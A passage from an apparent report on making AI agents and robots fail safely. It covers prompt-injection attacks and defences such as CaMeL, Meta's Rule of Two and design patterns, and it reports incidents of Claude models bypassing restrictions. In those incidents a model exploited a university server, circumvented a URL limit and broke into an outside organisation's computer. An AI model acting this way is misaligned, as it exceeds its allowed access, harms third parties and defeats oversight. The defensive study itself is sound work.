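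Blocking outgoing connections by default makes it harder for an attacker to get stolen data out. Removing the email tool is not enough, because an agent can also leak data through a link in its answer, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The attacker has the agent put the private data into the link's address, and the data reaches the attacker's server when the user clicks.

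Permissions can also depend on what the agent has read. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. Nobody would let a stranger send email from their account, so a model that is reading a stranger's message shouldn't be able to either.

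All of these limits apply to whole tools or accounts, which is often too coarse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take with it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. A hidden instruction can make it send secrets in a plausible-looking message, which a rule that permits email will let through.

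### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple way to decide which abilities an agent may combine. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

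Meta's example is an email assistant that has all three properties. A spam message contains instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one prevents it.

| Property removed | How the assistant works instead | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with everyone else's mail |
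| B | It has no private data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | Help with the real inbox |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Time spent on checking |

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent. An agent can also switch properties during a session. For example, it could search the web, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens the company's files. A hidden instruction from the web may still influence the agent, but the agent can no longer send the files anywhere.

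A developer can apply this rule without predicting any particular attack, but it mainly prevents the worst outcomes. Meta says the rule doesn't cover spam or false information in the agent's answers. The agent that sent the false police tip would probably have satisfied it, because filling in a public form requires no private data.

### How CaMeL handles a hostile email

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025 by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich, lets an agent keep all three properties but controls how data moves between its tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model makes the plan and never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

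Suppose a user tells an email assistant to find Anna's new address in her latest email and send her the budget. An attacker has sent an email in Anna's name that gives the attacker's address as her new one. The email also contains a hidden instruction to forward every invoice to that address.

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that gets Anna's latest email, has the quarantined model extract an address from it, opens the budget and sends it to that address.
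2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. It stores the text under a name, so the privileged model can refer to the email without seeing what it says.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. It may follow the hidden instruction, but all it can do is return some text, which the interpreter stores as the address. No step in the plan forwards invoices, so the invoices stay where they are.
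4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address has an untrusted source, because it came from an email. The budget's permitted readers are the user and the finance team.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the tool call and the labels to a policy engine, a set of short Python functions that each return "allow" or "deny". One of them says that a file may go only to its permitted readers. The attacker's address doesn't belong to any of them, so the engine blocks the transfer.

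The fixed plan protected the invoices, but without the labels the assistant would still have sent the budget to the attacker. Neither safeguard depended on detecting that the email was hostile.

The protection depends on the user's request being trustworthy. If a user copies hostile text into the request, the privileged model receives it directly. The protection also depends on the policies being correct, and strict policies block legitimate work. If Anna really had written the email, the engine would still have blocked her new address, because it wasn't on the budget's list of readers.

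### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL's designers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Other groups have since measured much lower completion rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini and also found that no attacks succeeded, but that it completed only about 30% of ordinary tasks. Both papers propose competing defences, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so these figures may understate how many tasks CaMeL can complete.

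Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacker, and CaMeL completed 49. Of the rest, 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a better model could fix some of those. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 more and probably caused most of the remaining 9 failures. A better model can't complete a blocked task if every way of doing it breaks a policy.

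*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a similar problem. With its policies switched on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with both models tested. The paper's own agent completed about twice as many, largely because it allows endorsement, in which a user or a rule approves a specific piece of untrusted data for a specific use. In the example, the user would confirm Anna's new address. Endorsement also lets some attacks succeed, because a user can approve the wrong address, but the damage is limited to the endorsed data.

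CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as without a defence. The extra computing is a particular problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the planning model produced about three times as much text as all the quarantined models together, because a plan written in advance has to cover every screen that might appear.

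This loss of usefulness should shrink somewhat over time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that it reduced usefulness less for the stronger ones. Open-ended requests will remain difficult, though. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a document says, the privileged model can't write the plan without reading the document. CaMeL loses the most usefulness on such requests, and Ma and colleagues found that attacks on unprotected agents also succeed most often on them.

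### What an attacker can still do

An agent that uses CaMeL can still give false answers. Suppose the user asks for a summary of today's email, and a hostile message tells the quarantined model to report that this afternoon's meeting is cancelled. The plan only shows the summary to the user, which violates no policy, so the user sees the false report and misses the meeting. The attacker still can't use the false report to read, send or delete anything.

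This usually counts as a safe failure, but the harm is bounded only if the user doesn't act on the summary in a dangerous way. An attacker could use a false summary to convince the user that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the user could then pay the attacker. Designers can't prevent that by restricting the agent's tools, but they could show the sender of each item in the summary, so that the user might notice that the news about the account came from a stranger.

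CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time, so they can't require something to happen. Nikolaou and colleagues use the example of an agent that handles security alerts for a company. Two of the rules it should follow are

Always( ticket opened ⇒ eventually, ticket closed )

Always( computer cut off from the network ⇒ a person has approved it )

An agent can break the first rule by doing nothing, which checking calls one at a time cannot detect. CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. It turns the plan into a diagram of every state it could lead to. A program called a model checker then searches every path through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can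 express, so the comparison shows which kinds of rule CaMeL lacks but doesn't measure how often that matters.

An attacker can also exploit the boundary between two agents even when CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends messages and a third coordinates them. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

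The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with its hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. All three agents ran without policies, and a policy on outgoing email might have blocked that step.

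To prevent this, agents can send each other instructions and data through separate channels, so that data stays labelled as untrusted. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. Despite the 0.2% rate, the attack on the job applicants shows that somebody who knows the design can get past CaMeL on each agent.

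### Six design patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs based on the same idea. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, all meant to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a wrong action from the list, if the attacker can write the request |
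| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get a wrong result for the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | A privileged model uses the tools, and a quarantined model reads the text | Falsify the values that the quarantined model returns |
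| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

The action selector is the safest and least flexible design. A customer-service chatbot might have three actions: linking to the customer's last order, pointing to the password settings, and pointing to the payment settings. Hidden text can't add a fourth action. But the chatbot can't read the order, so it can't answer questions about it.

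Map-reduce allows more, and the remaining harm is easy to work out. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accountants. If one agent reads every file, a hostile file can include instructions to send the attacker other files from the folder. Map-reduce instead has a separate copy of the model read each file and report only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can then do no more than get itself counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by writing a fake one.

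Context minimisation protects against a hostile user, whereas most of the other patterns rely on the user being trustworthy. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a price and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search and then deletes the request, so the instruction is gone by the time the model writes the quote.

None of the patterns suits a general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The researchers recommend building agents for narrower jobs and combining patterns. For an email and calendar assistant, they consider the plan-then-execute, dual-model and code-then-execute patterns.

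As of late 2026, companies commonly recommend the simpler limits in their published advice, but there is little public evidence of products that use the stricter patterns in full. Google described a partial version for its Chrome browser in December 2025, in which a second model can veto each action that the browser's agent proposes. The second model sees a description of the action but not the web page. CaMeL is available as research code, and its published results come from benchmarks. Its low completion rates are one likely reason companies have been slow to adopt it, since customers would notice an assistant that fails at half its tasks long before they noticed an attack.

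### Refusals, safe completions and filters

Limits on tools do not prevent harmful answers, so developers also train the model to fail safely. The traditional method is to train it to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. Refusal is also all or nothing, so a model that misjudges the request may answer it in full.

OpenAI introduced an alternative, safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The training grades the model's answer instead of the user's request. It penalizes answers that break the safety rules, more heavily for more serious breaches, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. If someone asks how much current it takes to set off a firework, the model can't tell whether the person is a technician or is building a bomb. A safe completion might explain general precautions and recommend the manufacturer's manual, but leave out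 the figures. OpenAI reported that when the new model did give an unsafe answer, it was usually less harmful than one from a model trained to refuse.

This form of graceful degradation limits the damage when the model misjudges someone's intentions. But it still relies on training, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker who keeps trying. It also suits answers better than actions, because a partial explanation can be useful and safe, but an agent can't partly send a payment.

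Many developers add a filter, often another model, that checks what goes into the main model or comes out of it. An attacker then has to fool both. The filter can also time out or otherwise fail to return a result, so designers have to decide what the system does in that case.

Suppose a filter has two seconds to check each message and runs out of time on one in 1,000. If it fails open, a service that receives a million messages a day will pass 1,000 unchecked ones to the agent. Ordinary messages are rarely hostile, but an attacker can get every message through by making it too long for the filter to check in time.

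If the filter fails closed, the long messages don't reach the agent, but the attacker can use them to stop it working. A single email is enough if the system halts the whole inbox when it can't check a message. Setting that message aside and carrying on with the rest means the attacker blocks only their own message. An overloaded filter is harder to deal with, because it delays everybody's messages. Until the filter recovers, the agent could continue to read and summarise but lose the ability to send, pay or delete.

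### Agents that work around obstacles

A limit can fail even without an attacker if the agent tries to work around it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal, most were cases of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

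In one case, after a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation. In another, several models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had set partly to block injection attacks. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. But the shortened links are a warning for anyone who relies on external limits, because the models bypassed a security measure just to continue their work.

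Sometimes the agent has no way to stop. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a hacking exercise from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the computer it was supposed to attack, making the task impossible. Giving up would have been a safe state, but the designers of the exercise had provided no way to do so, and the model tried eight times to exit without success. It then looked for other ways to finish. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into a computer belonging to an unrelated organisation.

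Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters as much as blocking the call, because a persistent agent would otherwise look for another way out.

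The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new detection and blocking tools stopped all known bypasses in testing. This is weak evidence that they would stop new ones, for the same reason that fixed attacks are a weak test of a defence. Anthropic is also removing or repairing training exercises that rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions. That may do more good, since a model that earns nothing for failing honestly has a reason to avoid doing so.

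In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. A model should fail a task if completing it would break one of the code's rules, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that a model must count any violation of the code as a failure, even if it finished the task. The draft also requires models to use only the access they need and bars them from bypassing restrictions in their environment.

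The code requires safe failure in almost the sense used here, but there is no evidence yet that it works. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also requires models to weigh the risk of harm against the downside of refusing legitimate requests, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement. A hijacked model may not detect that it is breaking a rule, so it still needs limits it can't bypass.

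Attackers have also exploited agents' persistence by using tool errors to steer them towards less protected tools. David C recommends logging failed tool calls and responding to them, because an attacker usually needs several attempts to get an attack right. A run of denied calls may mean that someone is probing the system or that the agent is looking for a way around a limit. In either case, it is sensible to stop the agent and alert a person.

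A second attempt need not be dangerous. If a plan breaks a rule in CaMeLoT, the model checker reports which steps led to the violation, and the privileged model writes a new plan. The checker examines each new plan in the same way, up to a fixed number of attempts, and the agent can't take any step until a plan has passed.

### Users who approve everything

Many of these designs rely on a person to approve whatever the rules can't settle, and people get tired of doing so. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and Meta says its rule can fail when users blindly confirm a warning.

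Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is an attack. The user sees one attack every 20 days, among 999 harmless requests, and by then is probably clicking "yes" without reading. If policies could automatically handle 90% of the harmless requests, the user would get about five requests a day, and roughly one in 100 would be an attack. Attacks would still be rare, but the user would have much more time to look at each request.

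The request should also contain the information the user needs to judge it. "Send the budget to this address?" is easy to approve by reflex. With CaMeL's labels, the system can add that the address isn't in the user's contacts and came from an email that arrived this morning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking the origin of data could make human checks more effective, though they did not test this on users.

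Human approval works badly for an agent that runs in the background, because nobody is waiting to review its actions. Meta is investigating whether other AI agents could supervise it instead of a person. A supervising model wouldn't get tired, but an attacker could target it with prompt injection too, particularly if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent it supervises.

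## How a design is checked against the requirement

To check whether a design fails safely, testers assume that an attack on the model has succeeded and try to use it to cause harm. An imaginary warehouse robot, for example, carries shelves at up to 2 m/s through aisles where people also walk. A model that processes camera images and speech controls the robot, and a separate safety controller reads a laser scanner and brakes if anyone comes too close. The model is the main controller, the safety controller is the monitor, and braking is the fallback.

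### List the harms and the safe states

The designers start by listing the unsafe behaviours. For this robot, the list might be:

- touching a person while moving
- raising or lowering a shelf while someone is within reach of it
- dropping a load
- blocking a fire exit for more than ten seconds

Testers can measure each item on this list, whereas two testers watching the same run might disagree about whether the robot was "endangering people". The last item is included because a robot can also do harm by standing still.

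The designers then choose a safe state for each situation.

| Situation | Safe state |
|---|---|
| In an open aisle | Stopped, with the brakes on |
| On a ramp | Stopped, with a mechanical lock that holds without power |
| Carrying a raised shelf | Stopped, with the shelf held where it is |
| In front of a fire exit | Stopped in the nearest marked bay, after driving there slowly |
| Touching a person | Stopped, with the wheels released so that people can push the robot away |

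Two rows can apply at once. If the robot is touching someone on a ramp and releases its wheels, it may roll onto them, so that case needs its own rule. The fire exit is also difficult, because the robot has to keep driving after its model has failed. The safety controller would need its own way to find the bay, such as a magnetic strip in the floor. It may be easier to keep robots out of that part of the building.

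### Give the model to the attacker

The testers disconnect the model and let someone playing the attacker send commands in its place. This covers every way of fooling the model, including those nobody has discovered yet.

| Command | Worst use | What prevents the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Charge at a person | The scanner and the brakes |
| Park | Block a fire exit | Nothing |
| Lift | Lower a shelf onto someone's hands | Nothing |
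| Speak | Announce that an aisle is clear when it isn't | Nothing |

The table shows three gaps before anyone has tested a robot. The designers could close them by storing a map in the safety controller that bars the robot from fire exits, adding a sensor that locks the lift when someone is near, and limiting the robot's speech to a few recorded warnings. After these changes, the attacker can still send shelves to the wrong place or leave the robot idle, but neither is on the list of harms.

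### Verify the fallback

Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the robot at 2 m/s². From full speed, the robot travels

2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.6 m

and takes 1.3 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 metres. The safety controller must therefore brake when the person is 3.7 metres away, which is more than twice the robot's own stopping distance.

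With a full load on a wet floor, the robot might slow at only 1 m/s². It then needs 2.6 metres and 2.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 3.7 metres in that time, so the total rises to 6.3 metres. If people can step out from behind a shelf closer than that, the robot has to drive more slowly. At 1 m/s on the same wet floor, 2.9 metres is enough.

The designers have to check that the fallback works from every state the main controller can produce, because under attack it may produce the worst one. An attacker might make the machine raise a heavy shelf to its full height and swerve, so that braking would tip the load over. Braking is then no longer safe, so the safety controller has to prevent the situation, for example by limiting the speed whenever the shelf is up. In the Simplex architecture, this is the requirement that the system never leaves the recoverable set.

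### Attack the monitor and the switch

The testers then attack the components that are supposed to stop the robot. They might try to:

- cover the scanner's window
- cut its cable
- flood the network that carries its readings
- replay a recording of an empty aisle
- shrink the protected zone through the maintenance port

The first three attacks should stop the robot if the design fails closed. For example, the robot can have brakes that need power to stay off, with a safety controller that supplies that power only while it receives valid readings. A replayed recording looks valid, so the controller also needs a way to tell that each reading is new, such as a signed counter. The last attack changes the monitor's settings instead of its data. A physical key can prevent this, as long as nobody leaves it in the wrong position, as someone did at the plant that Triton infected.

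A new protection can also weaken an old one. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) gives the example of a firewall that blocks safety-critical messages because engineers placed it on the channel that carries them. Safety measures can likewise give intruders new targets. Engineers usually look for such conflicts by hand, using descriptions in ordinary language. Dantas and Nigam instead wrote the purpose, assumptions and consequences of common designs as logical rules, so that a program can find the conflicts. Whichever method they use, testers should check for conflicts again after every fix.

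### Search for harm in closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the robot's actions change what it sees next. The testers run the complete robot in a simulator, and later in a hall with dummies, while a search program varies the attack. The program can change the position of a sticker, the words from a loudspeaker and the timing of each.

The choice of score matters most. As the driving studies found, counting the model's errors is a poor guide to harm.

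A better score is the smallest gap between the moving robot and a dummy. A run with a gap of 0.4 metres breaks no rule, but it is closer to an accident than a run with a gap of 2 metres, so the program can start from it and work towards a collision. The other harms on the list need their own scores, such as the time spent in front of a fire exit. The testers should then repeat the worst attacks on a real robot, because the simulator may not accurately reproduce things like grip and glare.

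### Trigger the fallback repeatedly

A fallback that works once may not work fifty times in an hour. Repeated stops heat the brakes, and hot brakes may take longer to stop the robot, so testers should measure the stopping distance on the last stop as well as the first. They should also trigger the fallback while the robot is restarting, when some of its checks may not be running yet.

An attacker could also stop every robot at once. If 40 robots stop and two workers, working separately, each take two minutes to reset a robot, the last one restarts after 40 minutes. Even if no robot stops in front of a fire exit, together they may block the aisles that lead to it. The workers may also get tired of the stops and tape over the scanners or widen the limits. To find out whether this happens, the testers have to watch the workers as well as the robots.

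### Two calculations that fail under attack

If the model and the scanner each overlook a person in one encounter out of 1,000, multiplying the rates gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. As with two sign readers that a single image can fool, this is right only if the failures are independent. The full formula is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(scanner fails, given that the model has failed)

and an attacker who has taken over a computer that both depend on can raise both factors to almost 1. If such an attack is under way in one encounter out of 10,000, both fail about once in 10,000 encounters, which is 100 times as often as the multiplication suggests. The true frequency of attacks is also unknown and may change as soon as somebody has a reason to attack.

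Using two different designs helps protect against shared bugs. Dantas and Nigam note that a backup with the same implementation as the original involves different assumptions about independence than a backup with its own implementation. But even two different designs can share a power supply, a network or a source of software updates. For each pair of protections, the testers should therefore list everything an attacker could change to defeat both.

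If a robot is tested in n random runs, each with a chance p of ending in harm, the chance that all n end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3,000 safe runs give 95% confidence that the robot does harm in fewer than one run in 1,000.

That claim covers only runs chosen in the same way as the tests. Suppose the robot hits someone whenever a certain poster hangs at a certain height, and this setup appears in one in a billion random runs. A million random runs would almost certainly end safely, and the bound of three in a million would be correct under ordinary conditions. But the bound would no longer apply if an attacker found the poster and hung it there deliberately.

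### Redwood Research's injury filter

An experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how much a system's results on random tests can differ from its results under attack. Redwood wanted to build a text filter that never let a description of an injury through. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues report the results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022).

One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described a character being injured. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the first model wrote another.

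The system can fail safely by discarding a sentence, and discarding a harmless one does almost no harm, so the researchers could set the threshold at only about 0.2%. At that threshold, the classifier rejected around a quarter of all harmless sentences. But when people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones a little over 49% of the time. A rate of 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

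The researchers trained the classifier on successful attacks to make it more robust. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased these passages to produce more. In a final round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that lowered its estimate of the chance of injury.

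| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find an attack without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find an attack with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

In the random test, both classifiers missed fewer than one injury in 1,000, and the results gave no sign that the training had helped. The attack times showed that it had, but one person could still beat the classifier in under half an hour. Ziegler and colleagues therefore suggest measuring reliability by how hard it is to find a new attack, since random testing requires very many samples when failures are rare.

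The contractors' later attacks also tended to be milder. In the worst of ten examples against the original classifier, a character lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the final one only implied that somebody's father had died. This difference turned out to be due more to the contractors than to the classifier. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research's follow-up that September, describes a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass the strict threshold. A researcher found the sentence in about 40 minutes with the tool, but was allowed to write it directly, which is easier than getting the story model to produce it.

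Redwood concluded that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. It had told the contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they wrote about borderline injuries, and the classifier never trained on the worst ones. The researchers also retrained it only once while collecting the final round of attacks. They suspect it partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. The final classifier resisted attacks written against earlier versions much better than new ones, so a test that reused old attacks would have made it look safer than it was.

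Much of the protection came from the threshold. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, the final classifier would have let through more than 99% of a set of tool-assisted attacks. The classifier was small, even for 2022, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do much better but not to change the basic situation.

Attackers have since become better at automating the search. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to find attacks and failed, so they had to pay people to find them. Programs such as those that Nasr and colleagues used in 2025, and AutoDojo in 2026, can now do much of this work. Testers and attackers can therefore both search much harder than Redwood could. The warehouse robot's testers should report how long they searched and with what tools, because finding no attack in a year is stronger evidence of safety than finding none in an afternoon.

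### When the safety response lets the attacker in

After a fallback has stopped a machine, people usually investigate, and their investigation can give an attacker new access. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) developed *Safety Graph* to find such cases in industrial plants. It combines three kinds of diagram that different specialists normally draw separately:

- An attack graph shows which steps an intruder can take and what each one makes possible.
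- A fault tree shows how small faults combine into large ones.
- An event tree shows what operators and automatic protections do after a fault, step by step, with a yes or no at each step.

Safety Graph describes all three with one shared list of facts, such as "the firewall is bypassed" or "the workstation is online". Each step requires some facts to be true and changes others, so a safety check can make a fact true that an attack requires. An AI planner then searches for a sequence of steps that leads from the intruder's starting point to a disaster.

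The researchers tried this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, with a simulated plant and a network of virtual machines. The worst fault was a rupture of the reactor. With only the attack graph and the fault tree, the planner could cause a pressure fault but found no way to reach a rupture. With the event trees included, it found a 19-step path:

1. The intruder gets through the firewall and interferes with the pressure sensor.
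2. An alarm appears, and the operator recognises the fault.
3. The safety procedure tells the operator to check the controller's program from an engineering workstation. The workstation was offline until then, and the check connects it to the network.
4. The intruder takes over the workstation and uploads a false pressure setting to the controller.
5. The pressure-relief sensor and the technical protection fail, and the reactor ruptures.

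The operator did everything right. Skipping the check in step 3 would remove the path, but that is poor advice for a plant whose controller may really be faulty. Podder and colleagues recommend isolating the workstation or adding security controls before it goes online. With this fix in the model, the old plan failed when the intruder looked for the workstation. Plant engineers should also run the planner again after a fix, in case it finds another path.

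The planner took 0.8 seconds for this plant, which had 32 possible faults and about 190 safety steps. Doubling the length of the plan makes the search take about eight times as long, but the method still handles much larger plants. The planner provably finds a path whenever the model contains one. But the model may be incomplete. It includes only known vulnerabilities, assumes that the safety procedures are fixed, and depends on experts to describe the same fact in the same way in all three diagrams. If the planner finds no path, an attacker with an unknown vulnerability may still have one.

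The warehouse robot could have the same weakness if a technician plugs a laptop into each robot that has stopped. Even if the fallback worked every time, an attacker who had infected the laptop could set off a false alarm, wait for the technician to plug it in, and then shrink the scanner's protected zone.

### Safety cases and defeaters

This work produces calculations, test results and diagrams, and somebody has to decide whether together they show that the robot is safe. Engineers do this with a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Regulators often require one.

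A defeater is a reason why part of the argument might be wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give an example from a small drone. The claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The engineers then have to change the design, find evidence against the defeater, or openly accept the doubt.

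For the robot, part of the record might look like this:

| Claim | True unless... | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it touches anyone | the floor is wet and the shelf is full | Braking tests in those conditions and a lower speed limit |
| The scanner detects anyone in the protected zone | an attacker replays old readings | Signed readings and a test with recorded ones |
| The robot did no harm in 3,000 random runs, so it is safe | an attacker chooses the conditions | The results of a search for attacks, with the effort spent |
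| A stopped robot is harmless | a technician connects an infected laptop | A laptop that never goes online |

Gohar and colleagues searched 20 years of literature for real defeaters and sorted them into seven broad categories. One category is faulty logic, such as arguing that a drone is safe because each of its parts is. Another is context, which includes wind, human error and interference that keeps the battery reading from reaching the ground. A third is weak evidence, such as a wind test without turbulence. The collection covers only six safety arguments from ten papers, because companies publish few of their safety cases.

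If a drone's last 100 flights went well, the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than about 3% of similar flights will fail. It is therefore a little harsh to cite the argument that such a drone is safe as an example of faulty logic. The mistake is to extend the result to stronger winds, an older battery or somebody with a jammer.

The method's main weakness is that the people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may overlook the defeaters that matter. Gohar and colleagues warn about this confirmation bias and hope that a checklist will help. An independent team with a reason to find problems would probably help more. Analysts also have to reopen the case when the robot's model or the warehouse layout changes, because an answer to a defeater may no longer hold.

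### What laws, guidance and standards require

Many official texts call for a fallback, and several require protection against attacks. None of the texts compared below explicitly requires a test that attacks the fallback itself, though the EU's Machinery Regulation comes closest.

| Text | Status | Does it require a fallback? | Does it cover attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, a fallback is one option | Yes, for the system as a whole |
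| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from January 2027 | Control systems must not create hazards | Yes, including attempts to create hazards |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | The system should be able to fail safely | Yes, as a separate evaluation |
| December 2025 guidance on industrial control | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, through attack tests of the AI |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles, safety) | Industry standard | Where the safety goals call for one | No, it deals with faults |
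| ISO/SAE 21434 (road vehicles, security) | Industry standard | No | Yes, through an analysis of attack paths |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 (functional safety) | Industry standards | Yes, where the risk requires one | Partly, through an analysis of threats |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and says that the solutions "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The next paragraph of the article requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and names poisoning and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. Article 15 largely covers these causes in separate paragraphs and mentions fallbacks only in the one about faults. A regulator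 could reasonably apply the paragraph about attacks to the fallback too, since the fallback is part of the system, but the text doesn't say how a company should prove that the fallback works under attack.

These requirements don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly.

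The same amendment removed machinery, including the warehouse robot, from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the robot's maker has to follow the Machinery Regulation as it stands, and must comply fully by 20 January 2027, according to *Stay safe and get compliant* in Controls, Drives & Automation. The regulation comes close to requiring safety under attack, because control systems must withstand deliberate attempts to create hazardous situations, as RISE, a Swedish research institute, explains in *the regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*.

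According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The warehouse robot's safety controller uses a laser scanner and fixed rules, so the requirement would not apply to it. Keeping machine learning out of the controller is good design, but it means the manufacturer may be the only one to check whether the controller withstands an attack.

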